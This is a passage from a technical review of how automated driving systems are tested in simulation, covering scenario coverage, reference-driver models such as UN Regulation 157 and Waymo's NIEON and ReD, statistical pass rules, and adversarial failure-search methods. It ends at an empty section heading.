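Liu and colleagues drew 36 cases from the three middle levels and ran each one three times, because both the system and the simulator can behave differently from run to run. A collision in any run would have failed the case and, with it, the whole competency. Autoware had no collisions in the 108 runs, although it reacted more cautiously than the testers' normal range in 81% of them.

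Three runs per scenario reliably catch only frequent failures. If the system crashes in a scenario one time in ten, it will pass all three runs 73% of the time. With 30 runs, it would pass them all only 4% of the time.

### The other thirteen competencies

The full test had 14 competencies and 783 cases. Autoware passed six: cut-ins, following a car, a car drifting over from the next lane, a pedestrian on a crosswalk, a stopped car partly blocking the lane, and traffic lights. It failed the other eight:

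| Competency | Cases | Runs with a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk | 33 | 78.8% |
| Oncoming vehicle drifting into the lane | 51 | 71.2% |
| Vehicle turning left across the path | 99 | 55.6% |
| Vehicle merging into a roundabout | 74 | 45.9% |
| Turning right | 37 | 32.4% |
| Merging into a roundabout | 40 | 6.7% |
| Vehicle turning right into the path | 72 | 2.8% |
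| Unprotected left turn | 91 | 2.6% |

Liu and colleagues label these figures as percentages of cases, but they appear to be percentages of runs. For the unprotected left turn, 7 collisions in 273 runs is 2.56%, while 2.56% of 91 cases would be 2.3 cases, which is not a whole number.

The testers left out the easy cases and sampled the hard ones most heavily, so the percentages are not crash rates for real roads. A 79% collision rate in the test doesn't mean that Autoware would hit 79% of the pedestrians who step into its path on the street. The percentages also aren't a fair way to compare competencies, since each competency has its own mix of risk levels.

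Autoware had no collisions in 150 runs with a pedestrian on a crosswalk, but 78 in 99 runs with a pedestrian crossing elsewhere. A team that had tested only the crosswalk might have concluded that the system could handle pedestrians. Perception errors can't explain the difference, because Liu and colleagues bypassed Autoware's perception and gave it the true position of every object. For the same reason, passing this test doesn't show that the system would have detected the pedestrian with its cameras.

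### What 36 passes can support

Liu and colleagues say that a system that passes every case has the competency "at a quantifiable confidence level". They generated 36 cut-in cases for a level of 95%, which seems high for so few cases.

Suppose first that the 36 cases had been independent random draws from all the cut-ins in the three middle levels. If the system would fail a share p of those cut-ins, the chance of 36 passes is (1 − p)³⁶. That chance is 0.05 when p is about 8%, so 36 passes would be consistent with a failure rate of up to about 8%. Lowering this limit to 1% would take 299 passes.

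The stronger claim also assumes that a system that passes one case will very probably pass nearby cases. Each pass then covers a range of gaps and speed differences around the tested case. Liu and colleagues make this range smaller at higher risk levels, so those levels need more cases. The size of the range depends on a constant that the testers choose for each risk level, not on measurements of the system.

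For cut-ins, they go further and set the probability of no hidden failure around a passed case to 1. Their confidence formula averages only over the area that the patches cover, so with this setting it gives 100% inside that area after a single pass. The 95% presumably refers to how much of the map the patches cover. Either way, the number does not come from evidence that there are no failures between the tested points.

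The assumption has some basis. Braking distance changes gradually with speed, and a car that stops comfortably for a gap of 8.0 m will normally do so for 8.1 m. Spacing the test cases evenly also works better than drawing them at random if failures occur in large clusters, because random draws can leave large regions untested.

### Is a neural network smooth enough?

A small change in the input can greatly change a neural network's output. Most neural networks are continuous functions, so a small enough change in the input produces a small change in the output, but continuity doesn't limit how steep the function can be. Driving also involves choices that can't vary gradually. A car either goes ahead of an approaching vehicle or waits for it, and near the switching point a tiny change in the gap can reverse the decision.

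Li and colleagues ran rationality tests on eight open autopilots, covering merges, lane changes and intersections. All four end-to-end systems sometimes crashed in a case after passing a harder version of it. Each did so in one or two of the four scenario types, in 1.7% to 7.3% of cases. Among the four modular systems, only Apollo did this, in 3.9% of lane changes.

Thirty-six cases could easily miss failures that rare. If the failures were scattered at random, a system that failed 1.7% of cases would have a 54% chance of passing all 36, and one that failed 7.3% would have a 7% chance.

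Autoware was not one of the five systems with that problem, which counts somewhat in favour of the Michigan result. But in Li and colleagues' tests, its stopping distance from 27.5 m/s depended on whether it was already braking. It needed 22.1 m more to stop when it began braking at that speed than when it passed through it while braking from 30 m/s. A map with two axes doesn't include what the car was doing beforehand, so two cut-ins at the same point on it may not be the same test.

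Irrelevant details can also change how a system drives. LMDrive, an end-to-end system, merged ahead of a car 35 m from the merge point. When the researchers added a second car at 45 m, behind the first, LMDrive waited for both. Other autopilots have passed a case and then failed it after testers rotated the whole scene on the map, with all distances and speeds unchanged.

The assumption is probably safest for a modular system in a scenario with one natural response, such as braking for a cut-in. It is weakest for an end-to-end system deciding whether to go or wait at an intersection. Most of the failures Li and colleagues found were near that decision, and all eight autopilots had some.

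A team can also test the assumption by running 100 new cases at random points between the 36 that passed. If all 100 pass, the failure rate between the tested points is probably below 3%. A single failure shows that at least one patch was too big. The team should also repeat some passed cases with changes that shouldn't affect the result, such as a rotated map or an extra car far behind.

### Three meanings of coverage

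Test reports often state that a set of scenarios "covers" driving, and the word can mean at least three things.

Coverage of parameter ranges is the share of a logical scenario's possible values that the test cases represent. The Michigan cut-in test covers gap and speed difference well but does not include curves, rain or motorcycles.

Coverage of situation types measures how many kinds of situation are on the list. The collision types in the Michigan test account for 63.3% of the crashes reported in the surrounding county in 2021. That figure is generous, because it counts a type of crash as covered if the test includes some way for it to happen. For example, one oncoming-vehicle scenario stands in for every head-on crash. Long lists can also be repetitive. Li and colleagues cite a test tool that generated 330 scenarios, of which 52 ended in accidents, but those 52 included only four distinct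 cases. Driving random routes doesn't ensure variety either, since the ten standard maps of the CARLA simulator contain only two roundabouts.

Coverage by exposure weights each situation by how often a vehicle will meet it. If a test set covers 99% of situations by this measure, a car that meets 200 situations a day will face two untested ones a day on average, and a fleet of 1,000 such cars will face 2,000.

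### Sifakis's objection

Joseph Sifakis, who won the 2007 Turing Award and is one of Li's co-authors, thinks none of this is good enough. He told the Chinese business journalist 肖 (2026), in *对话图灵奖得主希发基思*, that without a coverage criterion nobody has a scientific basis for saying a robotaxi is safe. Engineers have such criteria for conventional software, he argued, but nobody has established one for automated vehicles. He was scathing about companies that offer ten billion accident-free simulated miles as proof, because they don't link those miles to real ones or say what weather, roads and vehicle set-up they simulated.

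Sifakis's alternative is to split driving into about 15 manoeuvres, verify each one, and then verify the combinations, which he concedes is harder. Fifteen manoeuvres give 225 possible sequences of two and 3,375 of three. Sifakis advises CaoCao, a ride-hailing company building its robotaxi programme around this kind of approach, so he has an interest in it.

Li and colleagues partly answer the objection themselves. For simple conflicts with one crossing or merging vehicle, they define coverage as the share of safely solvable cases that a set of tests accounts for. But the measure is valid only for a system with both rationality and determinacy, and none of the eight autopilots had both.

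Another reply is that a safety claim may not need this kind of coverage. A polling firm doesn't have to interview every type of voter if it samples at random. Similarly, a team that tests random situations from real traffic can put an upper limit on the failure rate without listing what it has covered. Liu and colleagues pair their scenario test with a simulated traffic test for roughly this reason. The team must then show that its sample matches real traffic. Sifakis raises a similar objection to simulated miles.

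His comparison also makes testing conventional software look slightly more reliable than it is. Tests can execute every line of a program and still miss a bug, so coverage shows only which parts of the code have been tested.

Passing a list of scenarios does not prove that a vehicle is safe, but it can support a limited claim, such as "no collisions in 400 random cut-ins on dry city streets in daylight". Teams should report the three kinds of coverage separately and name what they left out.

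### Ordinary conditions and the mix of cases

Liu and colleagues state that over 90% of automated-vehicle crashes happen with no unusual road conditions and no dangerous behaviour beforehand. They therefore argue against concentrating on the strange cases that attract testers, such as a mattress on the motorway.

Their source for this is *A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents* (Abdel-Aty and Ding, 2024), which compared 2,100 crashes of automated or driver-assisted vehicles with 35,113 crashes of human-driven vehicles. The 90% is best treated as a rough indication, because it may partly describe cars in which a human was still responsible.

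Even an exact figure would not show that ordinary conditions are more dangerous, because most driving takes place in them. Suppose 90% of crashes happened in ordinary conditions. Unusual conditions would be about twice as dangerous per mile if 95% of the miles were ordinary, but less than half as dangerous if only 80% were. The early California reports also suggest that in many of the ordinary crashes, another driver bumped the self-driving car from behind.

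*Analysis of safety risks in mixed driving of manual and automatic vehicles* (He, Xia and Dai, 2025) combined California crash reports, data on emergency braking by driverless taxis in China, and a questionnaire. The risk factors it found include both ordinary conditions, such as weekdays and multi-lane roads, and adverse environments.

The finding does support keeping plenty of ordinary cases in the test set. Many teams skip them as too easy, which is justified only for a system that has rationality. The Michigan test leaves out the trivial level, which corresponds to roughly the gentlest fifth of human braking in the recordings. Some of those cases would still be worth running for an end-to-end system, because simulating them takes few resources and a crash in one would be alarming.

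A team that can run 1,000 cut-in cases could draw 400 at random in the proportions found in traffic, spread 400 across the medium and high risk levels, and keep 200 to test the gaps between passed cases and the area near any failure. If the 400 random cases all pass, the failure rate for everyday cut-ins is probably below 0.75%. The other 600 can't be included in that estimate because the team chose them for their difficulty or their position relative to earlier results, but they are more likely to reveal something to fix.

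## Deciding whether the system passed

After 1,000 simulated cut-ins, a team needs a rule for sorting the recordings into passes and failures. Judging only by whether the car collided would fail some systems that did nothing wrong and pass others that drove badly.

### What a collision count misses

Some collisions are unavoidable. If a much slower car swerves into the lane 3 m ahead, no driver can stop in time. A vehicle waiting at a red light cannot avoid being hit from behind. A team that counts these collisions as failures will either reject every system or delete its hardest scenarios.

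A run without a collision can still be dangerous, for example if the ego vehicle passes a child at 50 km/h with 30 cm to spare and the child happens to stand still. A vehicle can also avoid collisions by hardly driving. A robotaxi might wait ten minutes behind a double-parked van and hold up the traffic behind it.

A better rule needs a measure of how close a run came to a collision and a standard for which collisions a driver should have avoided.

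### Measuring near misses

Crashes are too rare to count, so testers use surrogate safety measures instead. The most common is time to collision (TTC). If a car cuts in 15 m ahead and the ego vehicle is 8 m/s faster, the TTC is 15 / 8 = 1.9 seconds. Testers usually record the smallest value in each run.

Time to collision (TTC) does not detect tailgating. A vehicle following 6 m behind another at the same speed of 30 m/s has no TTC because the closing speed is zero, although it would cover those 6 m in 0.2 seconds. Testers also need to record this time gap.

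Where paths cross, post-encroachment time (PET) is often more useful than TTC. It is the time between one road user leaving the shared patch of road and the other arriving there. If a cyclist's back wheel clears the patch at 12.0 seconds and the ego vehicle's bumper reaches it at 13.2 seconds, the PET is 1.2 seconds. PET is calculated from what happened, without TTC's assumption that both parties keep their present speeds. But the same 1.2 seconds could follow a gentle early slowdown or a last-moment emergency stop, so testers should also check the hardest braking.

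No single threshold works in every scenario. A time-to-collision of 1.9 seconds is worrying in a fast cut-in but normal for a car creeping towards a queue at 1 m/s. A small margin also doesn't show whether a good driver would have kept a larger one.

### The careful driver in UN Regulation 157

To decide whether the system should have avoided a collision, testers run a reference driver, which is a model of a competent human driver, through the same scenario. If the reference driver avoids the collision and the system does not, the system fails. If neither avoids it, the testers treat the collision as unavoidable.

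UN Regulation 157 sets requirements for automated lane keeping on motorways. Where it has no specific rule, UNECE, the UN commission that publishes it, requires the system to do at least as well as "a competent and careful human driver". An annex offers two driver models as guidance. Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024), in *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, describe how the simpler one handles a cut-in:

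- It does not react until the other car is more than 0.375 m from the centre of its own lane.
- It then takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking.
- It brakes only if the TTC is below 2 seconds.
- Its braking builds up over 0.6 seconds to a limit of 7.6 m/s².

Suppose the ego vehicle is closing at 8 m/s when the other car crosses the 0.375 m line. In the 1.15 seconds before braking starts, it uses up 8 × 1.15 = 9.2 m of the gap. The formula from the Michigan cut-in test, (closing speed)² / (2 × gap), then gives the braking needed:

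| Gap at the start | Gap left after 1.15 s | Braking needed | Avoidable at 7.6 m/s²? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 m | 5.8 m | 64 / 11.6 = 5.5 m/s² | Yes |
| 12 m | 2.8 m | 64 / 5.6 = 11.4 m/s² | No |

This calculation puts the threshold at 13.4 m. A system fails if it hits the other car from farther away, such as 15 m, but a collision from a shorter distance, such as 12 m, is excusable.

The calculation assumes that the brakes reach full force instantly. With the 0.6-second build-up included, the model needs 15.7 m to avoid a collision, so it would also hit the car in the 15 m case, at a closing speed of about 3 m/s. Testers should therefore run the full model instead of this simplified calculation whenever a case is close to the boundary between collision and no collision.

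UNECE also has a binding rule for cut-ins. The system must avoid a collision if, when the other car's tyre is 0.3 m over the lane marking, the TTC is more than the closing speed in m/s divided by 12, plus 0.35 seconds. The rule applies only if the other car holds a steady speed and its sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds. At a closing speed of 8 m/s, the limit is 1.02 seconds, or a gap of 8.1 m. If the car took 0.8 seconds to move from the 0.375 m line to this point, the gap was 14.5 m when it started. In this example, the system must avoid a collision that the full driver model would not avoid.

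### Whether the UN models drive like careful people

Olleja and colleagues tested both models on 38 near-crashes from a US study that had fitted volunteers' cars with cameras and radar. In each one, a car cut in and the volunteer braked in time. The researchers removed the human braking, let each model take over, and compared the results.

The simpler model reacted in 34 of the cases. It braked later than the human in 27 of them, with a median delay of half a second, and it crashed in three. In those three, the other car was moving sideways quickly. The model uses only the car's position and always waits the same time, so it can't react faster when the car is moving quickly.

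The second model, the Fuzzy Safety Model, predicts where both cars are going and brakes in proportion to the risk. It had no crashes, but it braked earlier than the human in 28 of 38 cases and more than 2 seconds earlier in five. In one case it braked for a car two lanes away.

If the reference driver reacts too late, collisions that ordinary people avoid won't count against the system. The comparison can also be unfair to the system if the reference driver reacts too early, because that driver may already have slowed down for a harmless wobble when the real swerve comes.

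The comparison somewhat favours the humans because the researchers used only cases without a crash. The effect is probably small, since only three of the 685 events they sampled from were crashes. The researchers also think these drivers were no more careful than average. If so, a careful driver would have beaten the simpler model by more.

### Waymo's Collision Avoidance Testing

Waymo compares its system with a model called NIEON, short for "non-impaired, eyes on the conflict". *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes this testing programme, which covers only conflicts that another road user starts. It is one of several programmes that Waymo uses to decide on a release.

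To choose the conflicts, engineers combine types of road user, starting positions and manoeuvres, then discard combinations that can't lead to a collision or that fall outside the ODD. They check the list against crash databases, recordings of near-crashes and Waymo's driving data. When Waymo prepared to expand from suburban Chandler, Arizona, to San Francisco and central Phoenix, engineers found in its data that crowds of more than 20 pedestrians were 50 times as common in San Francisco. They added scenarios in which someone breaks out of a crowd into the vehicle's path.

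The final set had over 13,000 scenarios. To check its coverage, the engineers reviewed 419 simulated collisions that might have happened on the road if a test driver had not taken over. The set had no equivalent for 106 of them, so the engineers added more scenarios. Kusano and colleagues point out that the set already covered most of the collisions, but a quarter is a lot to miss after years of building such lists.

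The engineers also want scenarios that separate good drivers from mediocre ones. They run NIEON with several response times and check that the slower versions collide significantly more often in each group of scenarios. If they don't, the group probably has too many scenarios where a collision is either trivial to avoid or unavoidable, and the engineers add others.

NIEON has no fixed reaction time. Its clock starts at the first surprising evidence of a conflict, an approach that *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (2023) also describes. A sudden event then produces a faster response than a gradual one:

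response time = intercept + slope × ramp-up time

The ramp-up time runs from the start of the surprising event to its end. With an illustrative intercept of 0.4 seconds and slope of 0.5, NIEON responds after 0.6 seconds if a car lurches across in 0.4 seconds, and after 1.4 seconds if the car drifts over in 2 seconds. Waymo fits the line to data from human drivers who were watching the road. For conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists, Waymo uses a smaller intercept, which makes NIEON respond faster and the test stricter.

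The engineers simulate NIEON braking, swerving left and swerving right, and keep the best result. A human would have to choose without knowing which would work, so in this respect NIEON is better than any real driver.

Waymo scores the results in 35 groups, defined by the type of conflict and the other party. It also scores all vehicle conflicts together, and all pedestrian and cyclist conflicts together. In every group, the system must do at least as well as NIEON at avoiding both collisions and serious-injury events. The collision measure excludes collisions in which the vehicle was stationary or was not hit at the front. A serious-injury event is a collision in which the estimated chance of a serious injury is at least 5% between vehicles, 1.5% for child pedestrians, or 10% for other pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists.

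These invented results, with 400 scenarios in each group, show why the groups matter:

| Group | Collisions, system | Collisions, NIEON | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-ins | 22 | 41 | Pass |
| Pedestrians stepping out from behind parked vehicles | 37 | 30 | Fail |
| Both together | 59 | 71 | Would pass |

The scores do not measure a crash rate, because Waymo does not weight the scenarios by how often they occur. They also leave out some consequences of the system's own manoeuvres. For example, if the vehicle swerves into the next lane and a third car hits it there, the test does not count that collision.

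A more serious gap is that NIEON starts the conflict with the ego vehicle's speed and position. If the system approaches a blind corner too fast, NIEON does too, and if both then hit a pedestrian, the system has still matched its reference driver. Waymo has to test separately for unsafe driving before the conflict.

Collision counts can be hard to interpret even when comparing two versions of the same system. One Waymo release had more simulated contacts with crossing pedestrians than the previous one. The older version had braked lightly and passed close by, while the new one braked earlier and harder. Waymo judged the new behaviour more cautious and did no further testing, since this group of scenarios still met the criteria. That may be right, but a reviewer should ask for the impact speeds before accepting that judgement.

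### Sixteen fatal conflicts

Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2026), in *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, made the same comparison on reconstructions of real crashes. They took ten years of fatal crashes in Chandler and simulated Waymo's system in place of the driver who had to respond to someone else's mistake. It had to take urgent evasive action in 16 conflicts:

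| | Waymo's system | NIEON |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions prevented | 12 of 16 | 10 of 16 |
| Reduction in serious-injury risk | 93% | 84% |

NIEON also made five of its six remaining collisions less severe.

Sixteen conflicts are too few to show that Waymo's system prevents more collisions than NIEON. Waymo's system prevented 12 collisions and NIEON prevented 10. Waymo's system had a lower injury risk in every conflict, so NIEON can't have prevented a collision that Waymo's system did not. The two therefore differed on prevention in exactly two conflicts. If they were equally good, there would still be a one in four chance that Waymo's system did better in both. Its 12 out of 16 is also consistent with a true prevention rate anywhere from 48% to 93%.

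All four authors worked for Waymo, which also built the system and the reference model. They first released the study in 2022, so it describes old software. Scanlon and colleagues also left out crashes in which another vehicle rear-ended Waymo's. That makes sense for a test of evasive action, but it means 75% is not the share of all fatal crashes the system would prevent.

### What the ReD model changes

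In 2026 Waymo introduced a successor called ReD, for "Reference Driver". NIEON mainly models when a driver reacts, while ReD also models how the driver decides what to do. Schumann, Engström and colleagues (2026), in *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers*, describe the steps:

1. The model estimates the other vehicle's distance and speed from its apparent size and how quickly that changes. At long range, it may not notice a small difference in speed.
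2. It simulates many possible paths for the other vehicle, favouring those that follow norms such as staying in lane. Once the other vehicle breaks a norm, the model stops assuming that it will comply.
3. It adds up "surprise", a measure of how badly its current plan is working out. When the total reaches a threshold, it makes a new plan.
4. It compares a limited number of plans, weighing the risk of a collision against harsh braking, leaving the lane and so on. Moving the foot between the pedals costs it 0.2 seconds.

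ReD therefore has to pick a manoeuvre without knowing how the others would have turned out. In simulations by Schumann and colleagues, the model followed another car that suddenly braked. At 15 m/s and a time gap of 1.5 seconds, the model typically just braked. In a run at 25 m/s with a gap of 1 second, it braked and steered towards the opposite lane, whereas the UN models can only brake.

Waymo says that ReD needs no human annotation, which would let it run on thousands of scenarios. Waymo also says that ReD can slow down before a conflict develops. A tester could then catch the system that takes the blind corner too fast, because the reference driver would no longer have to match its speed.

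The published evidence is narrower than that. Schumann and colleagues set the model's parameters by hand to match how humans behave when following a braking car and when facing an oncoming one. With the same parameters, the model also reproduced human responses to a car that failed to yield at an intersection. This is a fair test of whether the model generalises, but all three scenarios involve only vehicles, while nearly half of Waymo's collision-avoidance scenarios involve a pedestrian or cyclist. The researchers also programmed the relevant norms separately for each scenario.

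A system that matches typical drivers may not match careful ones, and someone still has to decide which settings represent a careful driver. Four of the seven authors work for Waymo, but the company has released the research code for non-commercial use, so outsiders can examine it.

### Turning traffic rules into checks

A reference driver is most useful for judging emergencies. For the rest of the drive, testers can check whether the vehicle obeyed the traffic rules, but they must first define phrases such as "a safe distance" numerically.

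UNECE Regulation 157 sets a minimum following distance. At 60 km/h, a car must stay at least 1.6 seconds, or 26.7 m, behind the vehicle ahead. A program that only checks this distance at every moment of a run will record a violation whenever another vehicle cuts in 15 m ahead. The regulation allows for this by requiring the car to restore the distance at the next opportunity, without harsh braking. The tester still has to decide how many seconds "the next opportunity" means.

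A lane change must not force a car approaching from behind to brake harder than 3.0 m/s², and the distance between the two vehicles must never fall below what the ego vehicle travels in one second. The calculation allows the other driver 0.4 seconds to react if the ego vehicle's sensors had a full view of the approaching car for at least a second beforehand, and 1.4 seconds otherwise.

Suppose the ego vehicle is travelling at 25 m/s and the approaching car at 35 m/s. With a reaction time of 0.4 seconds, the approaching car closes 4 m before braking and 10² / (2 × 3) = 16.7 m while braking, and 25 m must remain between the vehicles. The ego vehicle needs a gap of about 46 m to start the manoeuvre, or 56 m with the longer reaction time. If it pulls out with a gap of 35 m, it breaks the rule even if the other driver brakes hard and nobody is hurt.

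The checking program should use the simulator's true object positions, not the system's list of detected objects. Otherwise, it will miss violations involving pedestrians the system failed to detect.

Rules also conflict. A vehicle may have to cross a solid line to get past a double-parked van. If the test program treats every violation as a failure, the safest way for the system to pass the test is to wait behind the van indefinitely. Testers can rank the rules, for instance by putting collision avoidance above lane markings, and add a rule about progress, such as moving off within 5 seconds once the way is clear.

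### Changes that should not matter

Sometimes nobody can say exactly what the right behaviour is, such as how far from a group of teenagers at a bus stop a car should pass. A metamorphic test doesn't require that answer because it compares two runs. The tester changes something that should not affect the driving, such as the colour of a parked car or the orientation of the whole map, and checks that the vehicle behaves as before.

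Other metamorphic tests check the direction in which the vehicle's behavior changes. For example, the vehicle should not pass a pedestrian faster when the tester moves the pedestrian closer to the road, or follow the car ahead more closely when the tester adds fog.

The tester needs to know how much the system's behaviour varies when the test conditions stay the same. Suppose a vehicle passes a group of teenagers 20 times at an average distance of 2.1 m, with individual runs typically differing from that average by 0.2 m. The tester then repaints a parked car, and the average over another 20 runs is 1.5 m. Chance alone would normally change the average by only about 0.06 m, so the car's colour evidently affects the system's behaviour. If the new average were 2.0 m, the difference could plausibly be due to chance.

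These tests check only whether the system behaves consistently, so it can pass them and still drive badly. For example, a system that ignores every pedestrian will pass all the tests that change only a pedestrian's clothes. The tester can also be wrong about which changes should not affect the system's driving. A dark car at night is harder to see than a white one, so braking slightly later for it may be reasonable.

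### Pass rules when results vary

If a system can behave differently each time it runs the same scenario, the team should choose a tolerable failure rate for that scenario and calculate the number of runs from it. To show with 95% confidence that a system fails a scenario less than 5% of the time, the team needs 59 runs without a failure, or 93 runs with at most one.

As with road mileage, the longer test is fairer to good systems. A system that fails 1% of the time has a 55% chance of passing the 59-run test and a 76% chance of passing the 93-run test. Running all 13,000 scenarios 93 times is impractical, so a team might reserve the longer test for scenarios near the limit of what the reference driver can avoid and for any in which the vehicle has behaved inconsistently.

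A team can also measure how much its total score varies between runs. Kusano and colleagues ran Waymo's whole evaluation about ten times with the same software. In 95% of comparisons, a group's collision score changed by no more than 1.5% of the number of scenarios, or 6 collisions in a group of 400. The pedestrian group in the invented example failed by 7, only slightly more than that, so its failure is open to doubt, as a pass by 3 would be.

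If a good system has a 5% chance of failing each group by bad luck, it has an 83% chance of failing at least one of 35 groups, assuming the groups are independent. The team will then want to rerun the failed group, but a system that fails a group half the time has an 88% chance of passing at least once in three attempts. The team should therefore set the number of runs in advance and count all of them.

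## Searching for failures nobody listed

A list of scenarios includes only the ones someone thought of. To find other failures, testers run a scenario, score how close the system came to harm, and use the score to choose the next scenario.

Suppose a tester wants to find a cut-in that makes the ego vehicle crash, and scores each run by the smallest gap between the two vehicles. Four random cut-ins give gaps of 9.0, 7.5, 6.2 and 3.1 m. The tester keeps the 3.1 m case and tries four slight variations of it, which give gaps of 4.0, 3.5, 2.8 and 1.2 m. Variations on the 1.2 m case might then produce a crash. If one cut-in in 10,000 causes a crash, random testing needs 10,000 runs on average to find one, while a search like this may need only a few hundred.

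The method depends on the score getting worse as the search approaches a failure. Li and colleagues found some failures right beside cases that the system passed. If the runs near a failure score well, the score can't guide the search towards it.

### An evolutionary search, step by step

The procedure above is a small evolutionary algorithm, because it keeps the most promising cases and mutates them. Software testers use the name "fuzzing" for bombarding a program with large numbers of altered inputs. Kim, Han and colleagues (2026), in *SafePlanner*, combined the two to test the planning part of Apollo 7.0, Baidu's open-source ADS, in the SORA-SVL simulator:

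1. They read Apollo's code to list the situations it distinguishes, such as following a lane or stopping at a stop sign, and found 80 possible transitions between them. Their maps and settings let them test 30.
2. They combined these transitions with up to 32 behaviours of one other vehicle, such as cutting in from the front left while braking. This gave 712 starting scenarios.
3. For each starting scenario, a program made copies and randomly changed the other vehicle's position, manoeuvre and initial speed.
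4. The program ran every copy and checked for a collision, a car that stayed stopped too long, or a failed mission, such as not reaching the destination.
5. It scored each run on the average distance to the other vehicle, the average distance from the lane centre and the average angle to the lane.
6. It kept the top-scoring copies and went back to step 3.

The 20,635 tests produced 520 failures, which the researchers traced to 15 causes. They patched four of the causes, and those failures disappeared.

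In at least 407 of the 520 failures, the car got stuck or did not complete its mission. The rarest cause, with two cases, was among the most dangerous, and a team that fixed the most frequent failures first would have left it until last. In these two cases, Apollo ran into a stopped vehicle. It had detected the vehicle reliably from about 20 m and needed only about 6.5 m to stop, but a step that smooths the path for comfort kept it from braking fully.

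The score in step 5 uses the average distance over a run, so the search could drop a near miss. A car that follows another at a steady 10 m has a smaller average distance than one that stays 30 m away for most of the run and then misses a collision by half a metre. The smallest distance in the run would be a better guide to collisions.

To see whether the guidance helped, Kim and colleagues ran the full method and three reduced versions for nine hours each. Random testing found 4 distinct bugs and the full method found 10. Removing either the systematic starting scenarios or the evolutionary step reduced the total to 7. The full method's lead over random testing is encouraging, but the difference between 7 and 10 could be chance, and the researchers did not compare their method with other published tools. The method is also not purely black-box, because it starts from a list of situations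 in the planner's code, which an end-to-end network does not have.

### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing (AST) looks for the most probable failure rather than just any failure. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) demonstrates it on a system that keeps aircraft from colliding, and *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) adapts it to a car approaching a crosswalk.

*The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer, 2020) describes the crosswalk case, in which the car starts 35 m from the crossing at 11.2 m/s and a pedestrian 2 m from the crossing walks towards it at 1 m/s. Stopping in 35 m takes braking of only 1.8 m/s², so a car that sees the pedestrian correctly should be able to stop easily. At every time step, the search program chooses how the pedestrian moves and how much error to add to the car's sensor readings. The simulator then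 advances one step and returns whether a collision has happened and how probable those choices were. The tester doesn't need access to the car's internal software.

The program receives penalties according to three rules:

- Each step costs more points the less probable the program's choices were.
- A run that ends without a collision costs a large fixed penalty, plus more for every metre between the car and the pedestrian.
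- A collision ends the run at no further cost.

Suppose the fixed penalty is 100,000 points, plus 10,000 for each metre between the car and the pedestrian. A run that ends with them 4 m apart gets 140,000 points, so any collision scores better, however improbable. To compare two collisions, the tester sets the penalty for each step to minus the logarithm of its probability. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the total measures how improbable the whole run was. If one collision totals 14.0 points and another 9.4, the second is e^4.6, or about 100, times as probable.

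The program improves by reinforcement learning, which means it repeats the task many times and favours choices that lose fewer points. The penalty per metre matters mainly before the program has found its first collision, because it leads the program to move the pedestrian towards the car.

Koren and colleagues point out that the probability of the most likely failure is an upper limit on the probability of each other failure. It does not limit their total probability. If the most likely path to a collision has a probability of one in a million, and 10,000 other paths are each half as likely, the total is about 1 in 200. The limit does not hold if the search has settled on a path that is more likely than similar paths but not the most likely overall, which the researchers warn can happen. The probabilities also come from the tester's own model of pedestrians. If that model assigns almost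 no probability to running, the search will rank collisions with running pedestrians far too low.

AST also works with commercial software. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) tests a commercial planner in Applied Intuition's Object Sim using AST and a second method that samples failures with a diffusion model. The programs exchange messages with the planner, so nobody has to modify it. According to the paper, the choice of search algorithm may affect which failures are found, which is a reason to use more than one. *Dynasto* (2026) combines both approaches described here, using reinforcement learning for the other car's behaviour and an evolutionary search for the starting conditions.

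AST can also compare two versions of a system. *Adaptive Stress Testing* describes a differential form that looks for situations in which one system fails and the other doesn't. A team could run it after each retraining to find where the new version has got worse.

### Scenarios from diffusion models and language models

Random mutations can produce unrealistic traffic, while a generative model trained on real examples can produce more realistic traffic. *Generative AI for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Song, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reviews 91 studies that use such models, mostly to create or transform scenarios.

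Developers train a diffusion model by adding random noise to recorded examples and teaching a network to remove it in small steps. The network can then turn pure noise into a new example, which in traffic is a sequence of movements. *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (Xiao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) presents CARS, a system whose diffusion model uses the road map and the recent paths of nearby vehicles to generate two seconds of acceleration and steering for one car.

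A model trained this way produces mostly normal driving, because that is what the recordings contain. The researchers therefore trained it further with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for approaching and hitting the ego vehicle. A separate program selects which nearby car attacks. It repeats the selection every tenth of a second but switches only when it has rated another car as more threatening for five steps in a row. Between 12% and 16% of runs included a switch.

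Language models can turn written accounts into scenarios, as Txt2Sce, described earlier, does with crash reports. Safa, Jiang and Zheng (2026), in *An LLM-driven Scenario Generation Pipeline Using an Extended Scenic DSL*, also use the sketches in such reports. They had GPT-4o mini fill in a fixed form with the weather, road type, vehicles and broken traffic rules, and then check its answers against the report. A template turned the form into a program for the CARLA simulator, with ranges in place of single values, such as 8 to 12 m/s instead of 10 m/s. They used these ranges to generate 2,000 variations of each crash.

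In 50 cases, the forms matched human-written ones 99% of the time overall and 97% on what the vehicles did. That accuracy doesn't extend to details the reports leave out. If a report omits the speed, the software enters 10 m/s, and if it omits the other vehicle's direction, the software assumes oncoming traffic as the most dangerous option. A tester should mark such values as guesses before calling the result a reconstruction.

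Safa and colleagues then ran the scenarios with Autoware and consistently reproduced the violations in the original reports, such as crossing into the oncoming lane. This shows that the scenarios are faithful to the reports, but it is weaker evidence of flaws in Autoware. In one case, the original driver's brakes had failed and the scenario forced the vehicle into the intersection, so the violation did not reveal a weakness in the driving software. The researchers also did not count distinct failures or compare their method with another search, so the experiment does not show whether language models find more problems than other methods do.

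The survey of 91 studies lists several common limitations of generative models, including heavy computing requirements and poor results on data that is rare in training. The second limitation is a problem for testing because the tester is looking for rare situations.

### Impossible manoeuvres and unavoidable collisions

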